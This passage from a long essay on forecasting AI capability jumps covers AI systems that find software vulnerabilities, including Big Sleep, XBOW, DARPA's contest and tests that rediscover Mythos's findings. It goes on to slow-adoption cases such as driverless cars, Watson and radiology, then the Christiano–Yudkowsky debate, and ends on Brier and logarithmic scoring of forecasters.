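The SQLite result prompted Google to try its own system, Big Sleep, on the same program. On November 1, 2024, Google reported that Big Sleep had found a more serious flaw there, apparently the first of its kind that an AI agent had discovered in widely used software. Google Project Zero (2024), the company's team of flaw-hunters, had helped the agent by giving it recent changes to the code and asking it to look for related problems. The team then tried to find the flaw by fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program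 huge numbers of random inputs, and failed after 150 hours of processor time. Even so, the team thought that a fuzzer built for the target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep. ITPro's *Google's Big Sleep AI model just found a zero-day vulnerability* advised readers not to expect game-changing tools any time soon, which was a fair reading of what Google had written.

Later that month, Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) reported 26 more flaws, which conventional fuzzers had found with the help of AI-written code. The same project had found more than 11,000 vulnerabilities in the previous eight years, so these 26 did not look like a major advance either.

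By June 2025, a commercial system from the startup XBOW had reached the top of the US ranking on HackerOne, a site where companies pay outsiders to report flaws. XBOW had submitted nearly 1,060 reports. *The Road to Top 1* describes the findings as fully automated, although XBOW staff helped choose targets and reviewed every report before submission. Companies had fixed 130 of the flaws, and 208 reports were duplicates. XBOW also wrote that the owners had confirmed every submission, but by its own count 125 were still awaiting review and 209 were merely "informative". XBOW did not give a cost. *XBOW on HackerOne* (Waisman, 2025) reports that the system also led the global ranking by August.

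Some observers told CyberScoop that XBOW was finding many minor flaws and would probably struggle with complex ones (*Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*). They were partly right, but the software's owners had rated a third of its recent findings high or critical in severity.

In DARPA's final that August, the systems searched 54 million lines of code and found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86%), along with 18 real ones, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The rules barred human help during the contest, according to the runner-up, Trail of Bits (2025). DARPA put the average cost at $152 for each successful task, but several teams could succeed at the same task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives total spending as $359,000, which works out at about $5,000 for each distinct flaw. Neither figure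 includes the cost of the two years that seven teams of specialists spent building the systems.

Kathleen Fisher, a DARPA official, said the contest had "fundamentally changed our understanding of what is possible", according to Nextgov's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity* (2025). By March 2026, the finalists had used their systems to find 83 more flaws in important software, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

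| Precursor | When it became public | Lead time to Mythos | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA semifinal | August 2024 | 20 months | Whether such systems could find more than the odd real flaw |
| Big Sleep's SQLite flaw | November 2024 | 17 months | Whether AI could search without a starting point, or beat older tools |
| XBOW's US ranking | June 2025 | 9 months | Subtle flaws in well-tested software |
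| DARPA final | August 2025 | 8 months | Whether a general model could do it without a specially built system |
| Opus 4.6's work on Firefox | By March 2026 | About 1 month | Building exploits |

The last row is stronger evidence than it looks. Opus 4.6 was a general-purpose model that anyone could pay to use. Anthropic sent Firefox's developers reports of 112 bugs the model had found, and all of them were real.

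### Whether older models could have found the same flaws

Soon after the announcement, several groups tried to rediscover the flaws Anthropic had made public. Their results seem to contradict one another, mostly because the groups gave the models different amounts of help.

The most widely quoted test came from Stanislav Fort, the founder of AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort showed eight small, cheap models the one function (a short block of code) that contained a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, and all eight found it. Only one fully explained the harder OpenBSD flaw, even though the question included a hint about where to look.

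Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) objected that this skipped the hard part. Semgrep, which also sells code-scanning tools, gave five models the whole file, thousands of lines long in the OpenBSD case, and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None fully identified either flaw in eight attempts. When Semgrep showed them only the function containing the flaw, the three best-known models recognised the nature of the FreeBSD flaw every time.

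| Test | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort | The flawed function, with background or hints | 8 of 8 models | 1 of 8 models |
| Semgrep | The whole file | 0 of 40 attempts (2 partly right) | 0 of 40 attempts (1 partly right) |
| David and Gervais | The whole file | 4 of 9 attempts | 0 of 9 attempts |
| Vidoc Security | The whole file, which the model first divided into pieces | 6 of 6 attempts | 3 of 6 attempts |

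The academic test in the table comes from *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026). Across six flaws, three models succeeded in only 6 of 54 attempts, and five of those successes were GPT-5.5's. The paper lists one of the other two models as Claude Opus 4.7, but the identifier it gives is dated May 2025, so the researchers may have tested a much older Claude.

The last result is probably the most informative. In Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three attempts, although the same model had missed it in all eight attempts in Semgrep's test. Vidoc, another security vendor, had the model plan how to divide the file and then sent a separate copy to examine each piece, so one copy examined the right function without anyone pointing it out. Each file cost less than $30 to scan. However,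 Vidoc had only partial success with flaws in FFmpeg and the encryption library wolfSSL, and it did not try to reproduce Anthropic's full exploit.

Dividing a program into pieces still leaves the problem of deciding which alarms to believe. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed. One model recognises all ten flaws but also raises a false alarm on 5% of the sound functions, so only 2% of its about 510 reports are correct. A second model recognises the same ten but raises false alarms on only 0.1% of the sound functions, so half of its 20 reports are correct. Both models would get a perfect score on a test that included only the ten flawed functions.

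After a reader's challenge, Fort showed his models the FreeBSD function with the flaw repaired, and they still reported a vulnerability in 13 of 19 runs. He published this result and then built a system to deal with such false reports. *System Over Model* describes how he had one of OpenAI's cheapest models scan the entire core of FreeBSD, about 35,000 files, and then review its own findings several times. Hundreds of candidates remained. Fort checked the top 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants, and some were real, including a memory error about 26 years old. The computing for all this work, including tests, cost less than $100.

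So cheap models could find some old flaws in a whole operating system, with a manageable amount of expert checking. That does not show that they could find most of what Mythos found. None of the four tests in the table included Mythos, and none made as many attempts as Anthropic had. A model with a 2% chance of finding a flaw on each attempt has about an 85% chance of missing it eight times in a row.

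Results from real projects are also mixed. Mythos found only one minor vulnerability in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was better than earlier AI tools. But those tools had already found a dozen or more flaws in curl, so there may have been few left to find. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* reports that Mythos accounted for 271 of the 423 security flaws fixed in Firefox in April. Opus 4.6 had already searched Firefox, which makes it less likely that it would have found all 271, but nobody has published a comparison at equal cost.

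Nearly everyone in this dispute had a commercial interest in it. Anthropic had a model to sell, three of the testers had competing products or services, and Schneier advises AISLE. One of those vendors, Semgrep, later published a comparison that did include Mythos. In *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, Claude Opus 4.7 found 23.5% of a different set of flaws and Mythos found 13.9%, and the same share of each model's reports was correct. Mythos was evidently not the best model for every kind of flaw.

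### Whether products warned better than papers

A security manager who followed AI systems for finding software flaws could reasonably have expected them to start finding old flaws in well-tested software within a year or so. Google's research result came first, but its own team doubted that the method beat existing tools, so a reader had little reason to act on it. XBOW's ranking and the DARPA final gave only eight or nine months' warning, but they provided many results on real software, judged by outsiders, which the research had lacked. AISLE had been finding flaws commercially since mid-2025, and by April 2026 it had found more than 180 confirmed vulnerabilities.

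The same systems gave almost no evidence of how well AI could build exploits. DARPA awarded prizes for finding and repairing flaws, and companies on HackerOne want proof that a flaw is real, which usually takes much less than a finished attack. Niche deployment shows which capabilities customers pay for, and these customers were defenders. Anthropic published the last measurement of exploit-building before the announcement, and the model it tested did badly. The UK institute's shrinking doubling time was a better sign, but it suggested steady acceleration, not a rise from two successes to 181 within one model generation.

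## Demonstrations followed by slow adoption, and how the cases compare

Security managers who took XBOW's ranking and DARPA's 2025 contest seriously turned out to be right. Twenty years earlier, a DARPA contest for driverless cars produced an equally impressive demonstration, but most of the forecasts that followed were years too early. A study of only successes leaves out cases like this, of which driverless cars, IBM's Watson and AI in radiology are probably the three best known.

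### Driverless cars

On October 8, 2005, five driverless vehicles finished a 132-mile course through the desert near the California-Nevada border. In March 2004, none of the 15 finalists had completed the route, according to DARPA, which ran both races. "The impossible has been achieved," said Sebastian Thrun, who led Stanford's winning team (Orenstein, 2005, *Computerized Car Is Champ*). DARPA's director wanted only to "take the technical excuse off the table" and did not expect a vehicle that the military could mass-produce, according to Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally*.

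Self-driving cars were already an old idea by then. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks recalls a talk he heard in 1987 about a car that drove itself on a freeway outside Munich.

In the 2010s, companies began to announce target dates for self-driving cars. Chris Urmson, who ran Google's project, suggested 2020, according to Business Insider's *These 19 companies are racing to put driverless cars on the road*. Ford aimed for 2021. The World Economic Forum's *When will there be a self-driving car in your driveway?* (2017) repeated an estimate that there would be 10 million self-driving cars by 2020.

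The companies missed these dates. In 2019, General Motors' subsidiary Cruise postponed its driverless taxi service in San Francisco to do more safety testing, as Emerj reported, and Ford's chief executive admitted that "we overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles". *There's No Such Thing as Self-Driving Cars, Not Yet Anyway* (2020) quotes him, but it was too pessimistic when it called a driverless future unlikely "in our lifetimes".

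Less than four years later, in May 2024, Google's former project, now called Waymo, was giving 50,000 paid rides a week. By spring 2026 it was giving 500,000, Oh reported for Sherwood News, and by September it operated in 14 cities, according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Growth then seems to have slowed. Waymo (2025) had said it was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026, but in November the company still reported only "more than half a million". A recall that year covered 3,871 of its cars, or about one for every 2,600 in the old estimate for 2020. (That estimate may have included cars that drive themselves only part of the time.)

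Urmson made a much better forecast in May 2018, when he expected driverless cars "in real numbers in five to 10 years". Bloomberg (2018) counted him among the optimists. The history of older technologies would also have been a good guide. Gross and colleagues found a median of 18 years from prototype to market, and Waymo reached 50,000 rides a week between 18 and 19 years after the desert race.

Self-driving cars in 2005 mainly lacked the reliability a taxi service needs, which a single race can hardly measure. A car that failed at random once every 1,000 miles on average would have an 88% chance of finishing a 132-mile course. But Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). At the same failure rate, they would have failed about 360 times a day.

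Waymo has partly made up for the remaining unreliability by employing people. Its cars in California stop for remote help about once every 200 miles, a distance not much longer than the desert course. Driverless cars also still have trouble on freeways, although the Munich car was driving on one in 1987. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, stopped them in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, and resumed them in July. On November 11, after more such incidents, California banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere, as Popa (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*.

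### Watson and cancer

In 2011, IBM's computer system Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* The next year, the Houston cancer hospital MD Anderson approved a project to build a Watson-based adviser for cancer doctors, according to The Medical Republic's *When it comes to medical care, the dreams of artificial intelligence*. IBM developed a similar product, Watson for Oncology, with the Memorial Sloan Kettering hospital in New York, and sold it around the world. IBM promised a revolution in cancer care, and one of its sales staff said the system could identify "even new approaches" to treatment.

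A 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT, *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, found that Watson's recommendations came entirely from doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, who entered them by hand. After nearly six years of this work, Watson covered seven types of cancer. More than 50 hospitals had agreements to use it, but only two in the United States had adopted it. MD Anderson had shelved its own project after spending $62 million, according to the trade publication CIO.

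According to Best Practice AI, IBM said that MD Anderson's system agreed with experts 90% of the time and could have gone into use. But agreement is a weak test, because even perfect agreement would not show that a system could improve on what doctors already did. When hospitals compared Watson for Oncology's advice with their own doctors', the two agreed for as many as 96% of patients with some cancers, but for only about 33% in a Danish study. Watson's advice came from one hospital in New York, so these figures probably reflect how closely other doctors' habits resemble that hospital's more than how good the advice is.

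Lynda Chin, who led the MD Anderson project, told STAT that teaching a machine to read medical records was "a lot harder than anyone thought", because the records were full of abbreviations, errors and shorthand. She also thought that even 10,000 lung cancer patients were too few to reveal which kinds of patient respond to which treatment. A *Jeopardy!* clue, in contrast, has a short answer that somebody has already written down. Watson's quiz win was at best an argument that a system for cancer care might be possible, not a working prototype of one.

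### Radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's creators, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". According to The New Republic, he thought it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. In 2017, a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia in chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*.

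When the ten years ended in 2026, the number of active radiologists in the United States had risen by about 10%, and their average pay in 2025 was $571,000, according to *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). American hospitals also offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025.

The economist Gans, who was in the audience in 2016, separates Hinton's prediction about reading scans from his advice about training radiologists. The advice was clearly wrong, but the prediction is harder to judge. Knowable Magazine credits AI with matching or exceeding radiologists' performance. Mousa is more doubtful, because most models detect only one condition in one kind of scan, and their accuracy can drop by up to 20 percentage points at a hospital whose data they were not trained on. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly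 overconfident AI prediction failed*, Hinton later said he had been right about the direction but wrong about the timing.

Newer general-purpose models do well on exams, but their scores can be misleading. In *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 85.3% of the image-based questions correctly. It still answered 74.3% correctly when the researchers removed the images, so most of its score did not depend on reading them.

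Even a perfect reader of scans would not have emptied the profession. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI took over all of that and nothing else changed, hospitals would need 64% as many radiologists, and the number of scans would have to rise by about 56% to keep everyone busy. Such a rise is less far-fetched than it sounds. Mousa reports that imaging per insured American grew by 60% between 2000 and 2008, when hospitals were replacing film with digital systems. (Radiologists who work remotely presumably spend more than 36% of their time on images, so they have more to lose.)

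American rules and insurance also favour keeping a person involved. Medicare pays for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and many malpractice policies exclude diagnoses that software makes alone. The head of New York's public hospitals has said that AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" now. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* disputes this. If he is right, regulation is the main remaining obstacle. But his hospitals would save money, and the tests at unfamiliar hospitals are a good reason to doubt his claim.

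### Capability or adoption

Watson was a false alarm about capability. Hospitals had little reason to buy it because it could not do what IBM promised. Driverless cars were also a false alarm in 2020 and 2021, when the promised dates passed and no company could run a large driverless service. By 2026 that had changed, at least on city streets. Whether the desert race was a false alarm or a good sign therefore depends on whether the deadline is 15 years or 20.

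Hinton's radiology forecast was wrong mainly about adoption. AI became good at reading many kinds of scan within the ten years he allowed, but the profession did not shrink as he expected.

Products can also be widely adopted before they work well, as happened with an earlier kind of software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. American regulators approved it in 1998, Medicare began paying extra for its use in 2001, and by 2010 clinicians used it on about 74% of mammograms. But Mousa reports that in a study of 430,000 mammograms, clinics that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. Niche deployment is strong evidence of capability only if customers can tell whether the product works. Companies could check XBOW's reports of software flaws one by one, but a clinic cannot easily tell which cancers it would have found without the software.

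### The jumps side by side

The table sets the AI jumps next to one another. The times are the lead times before each event.

| Event | Kind of jump | First public precursor | Last public precursor | Known only to insiders | What stayed undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | Contest score, then faster progress | LeNet, 14 years | Records on small photographs, 8 months | Nothing known | Whether the method would work on large, varied photographs |
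| AlphaGo's first win over a professional (announced 2016) | Beaten forecasts; a disputed break in the trend | Monte Carlo tree search, 10 years | Facebook's darkforest, under 4 months | The win itself, 3½ months | How much effort Google would make |
| ChatGPT (2022) | Public use | GPT-3, 30 months | Character.AI, 2–3 months | Test versions, and GPT-4 | How many people would want it |
| 50% on MATH (2022) | Test score far above forecasts | Training on mathematical text, 16 months | PaLM, under 3 months | Google's unpublished results | What large-scale training on mathematics would add |
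| Olympiad gold (2025) | Beaten forecasts | AlphaGeometry, 18 months | US olympiad problems, weeks | OpenAI's project, a few months at most | Whether language models could solve harder problems |
| Navier–Stokes (2026) | Beaten forecasts | Erdős problems, 8 months | Euler equations, 12 hours | The Euler result, 23 days | How hard the problem was |
| Riemann hypothesis (2026) | Beaten forecasts | Erdős problems, 10 months | Weakened version, 6 weeks | The proof, 4 days | How hard the problem was |
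| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Faster than the trend in hacking skill | DARPA semifinal, 20 months | Opus 4.6's work on Firefox, 1 month | The model itself | How well AI could build exploits |

All eight events had public precursors, but that means little in hindsight. The last column is more informative because it shows that, in each case, the precursors did not settle what later surprised people, such as the size of ChatGPT's audience.

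The first precursors seem to get closer to the event over time, from more than a decade for AlexNet to less than a year for the Riemann hypothesis. This is partly because AI research has sped up and partly because of how far back the search went in each case. Tracing ChatGPT back to the neural networks of the 1990s would give it a lead time of decades as well. The last precursors are less arbitrary, and all except AlexNet's came within four months of the event.

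From AlphaGo onwards, insiders always knew something a few days to several months before the public did. This advantage was often smaller than outsiders imagine. For example, OpenAI's staff had access to ChatGPT before its release but still badly misjudged how many people would use it.

Most of the jumps, unlike the slow cases, also came in tasks that tolerate many failures, which people could have noticed beforehand. To prove a theorem or find a flaw in a browser, a system has to succeed only once, and somebody can check the results and discard the failures. Claude's failed attempts at the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026, for example, did no harm. Taxi companies and hospitals cannot discard bad trips or missed tumours. Progress from one success in a hundred to one in ten can therefore be a breakthrough in mathematics, while a self-driving car that improves by the same amount is still useless.

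Brooks argues that even software usually takes 20 years or more to spread, because businesses are slow to change how they work. ChatGPT is an obvious exception, because people could try it without any business having to reorganise, and they could ignore bad answers.

Lead times are generally much shorter if we exclude paper results and count as precursors only working systems that could already do a recognisable version of the same task fairly well. For AlphaGo, the lead time falls from ten years to three or four, counting from the four-stone wins over professionals. For the 50% score on MATH it falls from 16 months to under three, and for the Riemann hypothesis from ten months to about six, counting from the disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. ChatGPT's hardly changes, because developers could use GPT-3 a month after its paper came out. For building exploits, there was no such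 system. Across the eight events, the median falls from about 19 months to about 10. These figures involve some judgement about what counts as "fairly well", but any reasonable choice shortens the warning considerably.

Forecasters might accept less warning if it meant fewer false alarms. In the three slow cases, the stricter rule would have excluded only Watson, whose quiz win was not a prototype of a cancer adviser. The desert race vehicles and CheXNet were working systems, and anyone who took them as a sign of wide use within a few years would still have been wrong.

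### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued for years about what a record like this implies for future AI. Christiano expects a slightly worse version to come before each major capability. If an excellent system would be valuable, a slightly worse one would usually have some value too and should be easier to build, so with many companies competing, somebody will probably build it first. He thinks large gaps can open only where few people have tried, and he explains AlphaGo this way.

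Yudkowsky accepts that earlier versions exist and that some measures improve smoothly. He objects that people often choose the smooth measure afterwards, and that even a curve drawn in advance doesn't show which scores will matter. For example, scores on standard tests of text prediction improved at roughly the same rate through 2017 and 2018, when the first language models based on the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, appeared. A forecaster could have extended that curve quite accurately without learning when a model would be able to write a history essay.

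Christiano is right about every row of the table if any worse earlier version counts, but about fewer rows if the earlier version has to be only slightly worse. InstructGPT was close to ChatGPT, and the silver-medal score at the 2024 olympiad was seven points short of the gold-medal score a year later. But on MATH, Minerva scored more than twice as high as the OpenAI model that anyone could have tested beforehand.

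The exploits are the most awkward case for him, because companies were already spending heavily on language models by 2026, yet Anthropic's results on the Firefox test jumped within one model generation. He could fairly answer that this was one test, and that Mythos was only months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's combined index.

Yudkowsky's position is too strong as a general rule. Yamashita extended the trend in Go and was wrong by one year, and Steinhardt's forecast for MATH in 2023 was within four points. Each had a scale with a long enough record or an understanding of what had driven recent progress, and each knew in advance which level mattered. Nobody had that for the difficulty of the Riemann hypothesis or the demand for a chatbot. Yudkowsky's point is more important for someone who wants warning, because the weakened version of the Riemann hypothesis was a clear example of Christiano's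 slightly worse version, and most people still expected to wait years for the full proof.

In late 2021, Christiano gave AI at most about an 8% chance of winning olympiad gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Both thought gold unlikely, but AI won it. Yudkowsky had given that result about twice the probability Christiano had, so someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right should now give Yudkowsky's view a probability of about 67%, which is a fairly small shift.

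Christiano and Yudkowsky would need more bets of this kind to settle their disagreement, because neither position is precise enough to test on past events. Christiano can interpret "slightly" broadly enough to fit most gaps, and Yudkowsky can decide afterwards which events mattered.

### How hindsight affects the comparison

Anyone who fills in such a table already knows how each case turned out, which makes that outcome seem more likely, as it did for Fischhoff's readers. People also misremember their own expectations. Before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, Fischhoff and his colleague Ruth Beyth asked Israeli students to estimate the chances of 15 possible outcomes for each trip, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. After the trips, they unexpectedly asked the same students to recall those estimates and to say which events had happened.

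For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had. The bias was stronger after a longer wait, with 84% of those who answered three to six months later showing it.

Hindsight makes people think they saw an event coming, so a researcher's memory of having expected AlphaGo's win deserves some suspicion. The same bias makes people less likely to remember being surprised. Accounts of surprise, such as Häggström's about the Riemann proof and OpenAI staff's about ChatGPT's audience, are therefore probably more reliable, and may understate how surprised people were.

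Registered forecasts avoid the problem of memory, but they don't help with the choice of precursors. One way to check that choice is to fill in a row using only what was known before the outcome. In early 2006, an analyst could have written one for driverless cars. The first public precursor was the freeway drive outside Munich, at least 18 years earlier, and the last was the desert race, a few months earlier. It was still unclear whether the cars could cope with city traffic. The row would have looked at least as promising as the one for Go, where programs still played at the level of weak amateurs. But Go programs beat a professional on equal terms within ten years, while driverless taxis took almost twenty to reach even 50,000 rides a week.

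## How forecasters should be scored on jumps

A forecaster who gave a 2% chance to something that then happened may have overlooked public evidence, or may have weighed it well and been unlucky. Enough registered AI forecasts now have known outcomes to compare groups of forecasters, but the usual scoring methods do not separate these two cases well.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 80 superforecasters and 89 experts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons, and could change their forecasts until October 31, 2022 (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*), a month before ChatGPT came out. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. For four of the AI questions, the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, compared the probabilities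 the two groups had assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. But the two groups were about equally accurate across all subjects. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations and was not statistically significant.

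The forecasts about climate technology help explain this. Both groups were too optimistic, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. In these examples, the experts expected faster progress in their own field than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate in AI but less accurate in climate. There were also few AI experts. Hadshar counts between five and nine on the questions about advanced AI, and if no more than that answered the olympiad question, one or two people could have changed the 8.6% figure considerably.

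Neither superforecasters nor experts, taken individually, beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. On a set of questions like that, expecting little change is a good strategy, and a forecaster can do well overall while missing every jump. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the medians did not beat the extended trend.

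### Forecasts for 2025

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) concludes from cases such as the 2021 MATH contest that AI has "consistently surprised experts for over a decade". The forecasts for 2025 don't fit that pattern very well. Around the end of 2024, 421 people answered a survey about the year ahead, and Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened.

| Test | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
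|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, and the one for SWE-bench was too high. The largest error was on Cybench, where the median was off by 20 points. Epoch AI read explanations from a few dozen forecasters and suggests two reasons. Some cited the test's difficulty instead of extending its trend. Many also thought companies would avoid reporting high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. This second mistake was about what companies would publish, so it is weak evidence of how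 well the forecasters understood the technology.

The survey's respondents were not typical, since the organisers found them mostly through a newsletter and social media, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Most other people may still have been surprised, even though these respondents forecast well. But expecting fast progress was not enough to do well, since those who expected such machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of its own staff did particularly well on Cybench. Each did worst on SWE-bench or RE-Bench, where they had expected too much progress, so judging them by Cybench alone would have made them look unusually perceptive.

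### Two ways to score a probability

The Brier score is (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score, in the form where lower is better, is −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. For olympiad gold, they come out as follows:

| | Probability given | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
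|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | (1 − 0.023)² = 0.955 | −ln 0.023 = 3.77 |
| Domain experts | 8.6% | (1 − 0.086)² = 0.835 | −ln 0.086 = 2.45 |

Both scores are strictly proper, which means forecasters get their best expected score only by stating the probability they believe. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) argues that such rules encourage people to be careful and honest. For example, someone who thinks an event has a 30% chance can expect a Brier score of 0.21 by saying 30%, compared with 0.25 for saying 50% and 0.30 for saying 0%.

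Brier and logarithmic scores differ most on unlikely events, and jumps are usually unlikely. A Brier score can't be worse than 1, so a forecaster who had given olympiad gold one chance in 10,000 would have scored 0.9998, barely worse than the superforecasters. The same forecaster's logarithmic score would have been 9.2, far worse than the superforecasters' 3.77.

The Brier score is also too forgiving, on average, of forecasters who underestimate rare events. Suppose an event has a 10% chance and a forecaster keeps saying 2%. The expected penalty, compared with saying 10%, is 0.0064 per question. Saying 40% when the chance is 50% has a larger expected penalty of 0.01. The logarithmic score instead penalises the 2% forecast about four times as heavily as the 40% forecast. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that a benchmark using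 average Brier scores will favour people who are good at near coin tosses over people who are good at rare events.

*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) recommends always reporting the logarithmic score, partly because it has a direct meaning in terms of probability. The difference between 3.77 and 2.45 means that the experts gave gold 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. But a forecaster who says 0% and is wrong gets an infinitely bad score, which no later success can offset. Organisers can avoid this by rejecting forecasts below, say, 0.1%.

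### What one event can show

Neither score shows which group was better calibrated. Forecasters are well calibrated if about 10% of the events to which they give a 10% chance happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Events to which perfectly calibrated forecasters give a 2.3% chance still happen about once in every 43 questions, and Olympiad gold might have been one of them.

The gold medals favour the experts by 8.6 to 2.3, or 3.7 to 1. That is useful evidence, but a handful of similar questions might not add much. If forecasters had faced ten independent events, and the experts had been right to give each an 8.6% chance, there would still have been a 41% chance that none happened. The superforecasters would then have scored better on every question.

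Good calibration is not enough, either. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals in which a forecaster gives each a 1% chance of becoming pope. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which cardinals are more likely to win. Someone who gives five front-runners 10% each, and has the winner among them, looks less well calibrated but is much more useful. Similarly, a forecaster who gave every imaginable AI jump the same small probability could be well calibrated and still provide no warning.

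### Why four AI questions are not four tests

If the four AI outcomes in the tournament were independent, we could multiply each group's probabilities. The superforecasters' figures would then imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500. The evidence would favour the experts by 65 to 1, which would be close to decisive.

But the outcomes were not independent. Better language models raised scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY together, and later reasoning models built on the same progress. In the extreme case, if a single breakthrough settled all four questions, the evidence would be no stronger than for one, between 2 and 4 to 1. A reasonable guess is that the four amount to about two independent tests, one of general language models and one of reasoning models, which would put the evidence at very roughly 10 to 1.

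Forecasters can look much worse than they are when the milestones they forecast depend on one another. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a breakthrough, and four milestones will all happen if it comes and all fail if it doesn't. A forecaster is right to give each milestone a 20% chance. But one time in five, all four will happen, and the forecaster will seem to have been wrong four times. If the milestones were independent, all four would happen only one time in 625.

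Dependence between milestones also rewards gambling. In this example, someone who says 100% for every milestone has a one-in-five chance of a perfect score, despite a much worse expected Brier score (0.80, compared with 0.16 for an honest 20%). In a large contest, somebody will probably take that gamble and will finish first if the breakthrough comes. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who admitted shaping his answers to maximise his chance of winning. They recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that no single event decides the ranking.

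Having many participants doesn't make up for having few questions. In the 2025 survey, respondents could give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the result. The range contained it for 87% of those who gave one for SWE-bench, 70% for Cybench and 58% for the revenue of three AI companies. The Cybench figure comes from 130 ranges, but whether each was right depended on the same result. If the best model had scored a little lower, many of the misses would have been hits. The average across all seven questions was 77%, which is close to 80%, but seven is a small sample, and Epoch AI notes that scores on the five tests tend to move together.

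### Scoring forecasters against what was public

Missing a jump is worse if the signs were public. A raw score can't take this into account because it compares the forecast only with the outcome. One remedy is to compare it with a reference forecast as well, meaning the probability that a stated rule gives when applied only to precursors that were public on the forecast date. The forecaster's skill is then

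skill = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ reference score).

A skill score of 1 means the forecast was perfect, 0 means it was no better than the reference, and a negative score means it was worse than the reference. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* describes the score as the share of the possible improvement over the reference that the forecaster achieved.

In May 2014, a forecaster could have been asked whether a Go program would beat a top professional without a handicap by the end of 2016. Continuing the old trend from the latest public precursor, Crazy Stone's win over Norimoto Yoda, puts equality with top professionals at about the end of 2017. A simple rule could centre a bell curve on that date with a standard deviation of two years, which gives the true date about a two-in-three chance of falling within two years of it. The end of 2016 is one year, or half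 a standard deviation, before the centre, so the reference forecast is 31%. Since the answer turned out to be yes, its Brier score is (1 − 0.31)² = 0.476.

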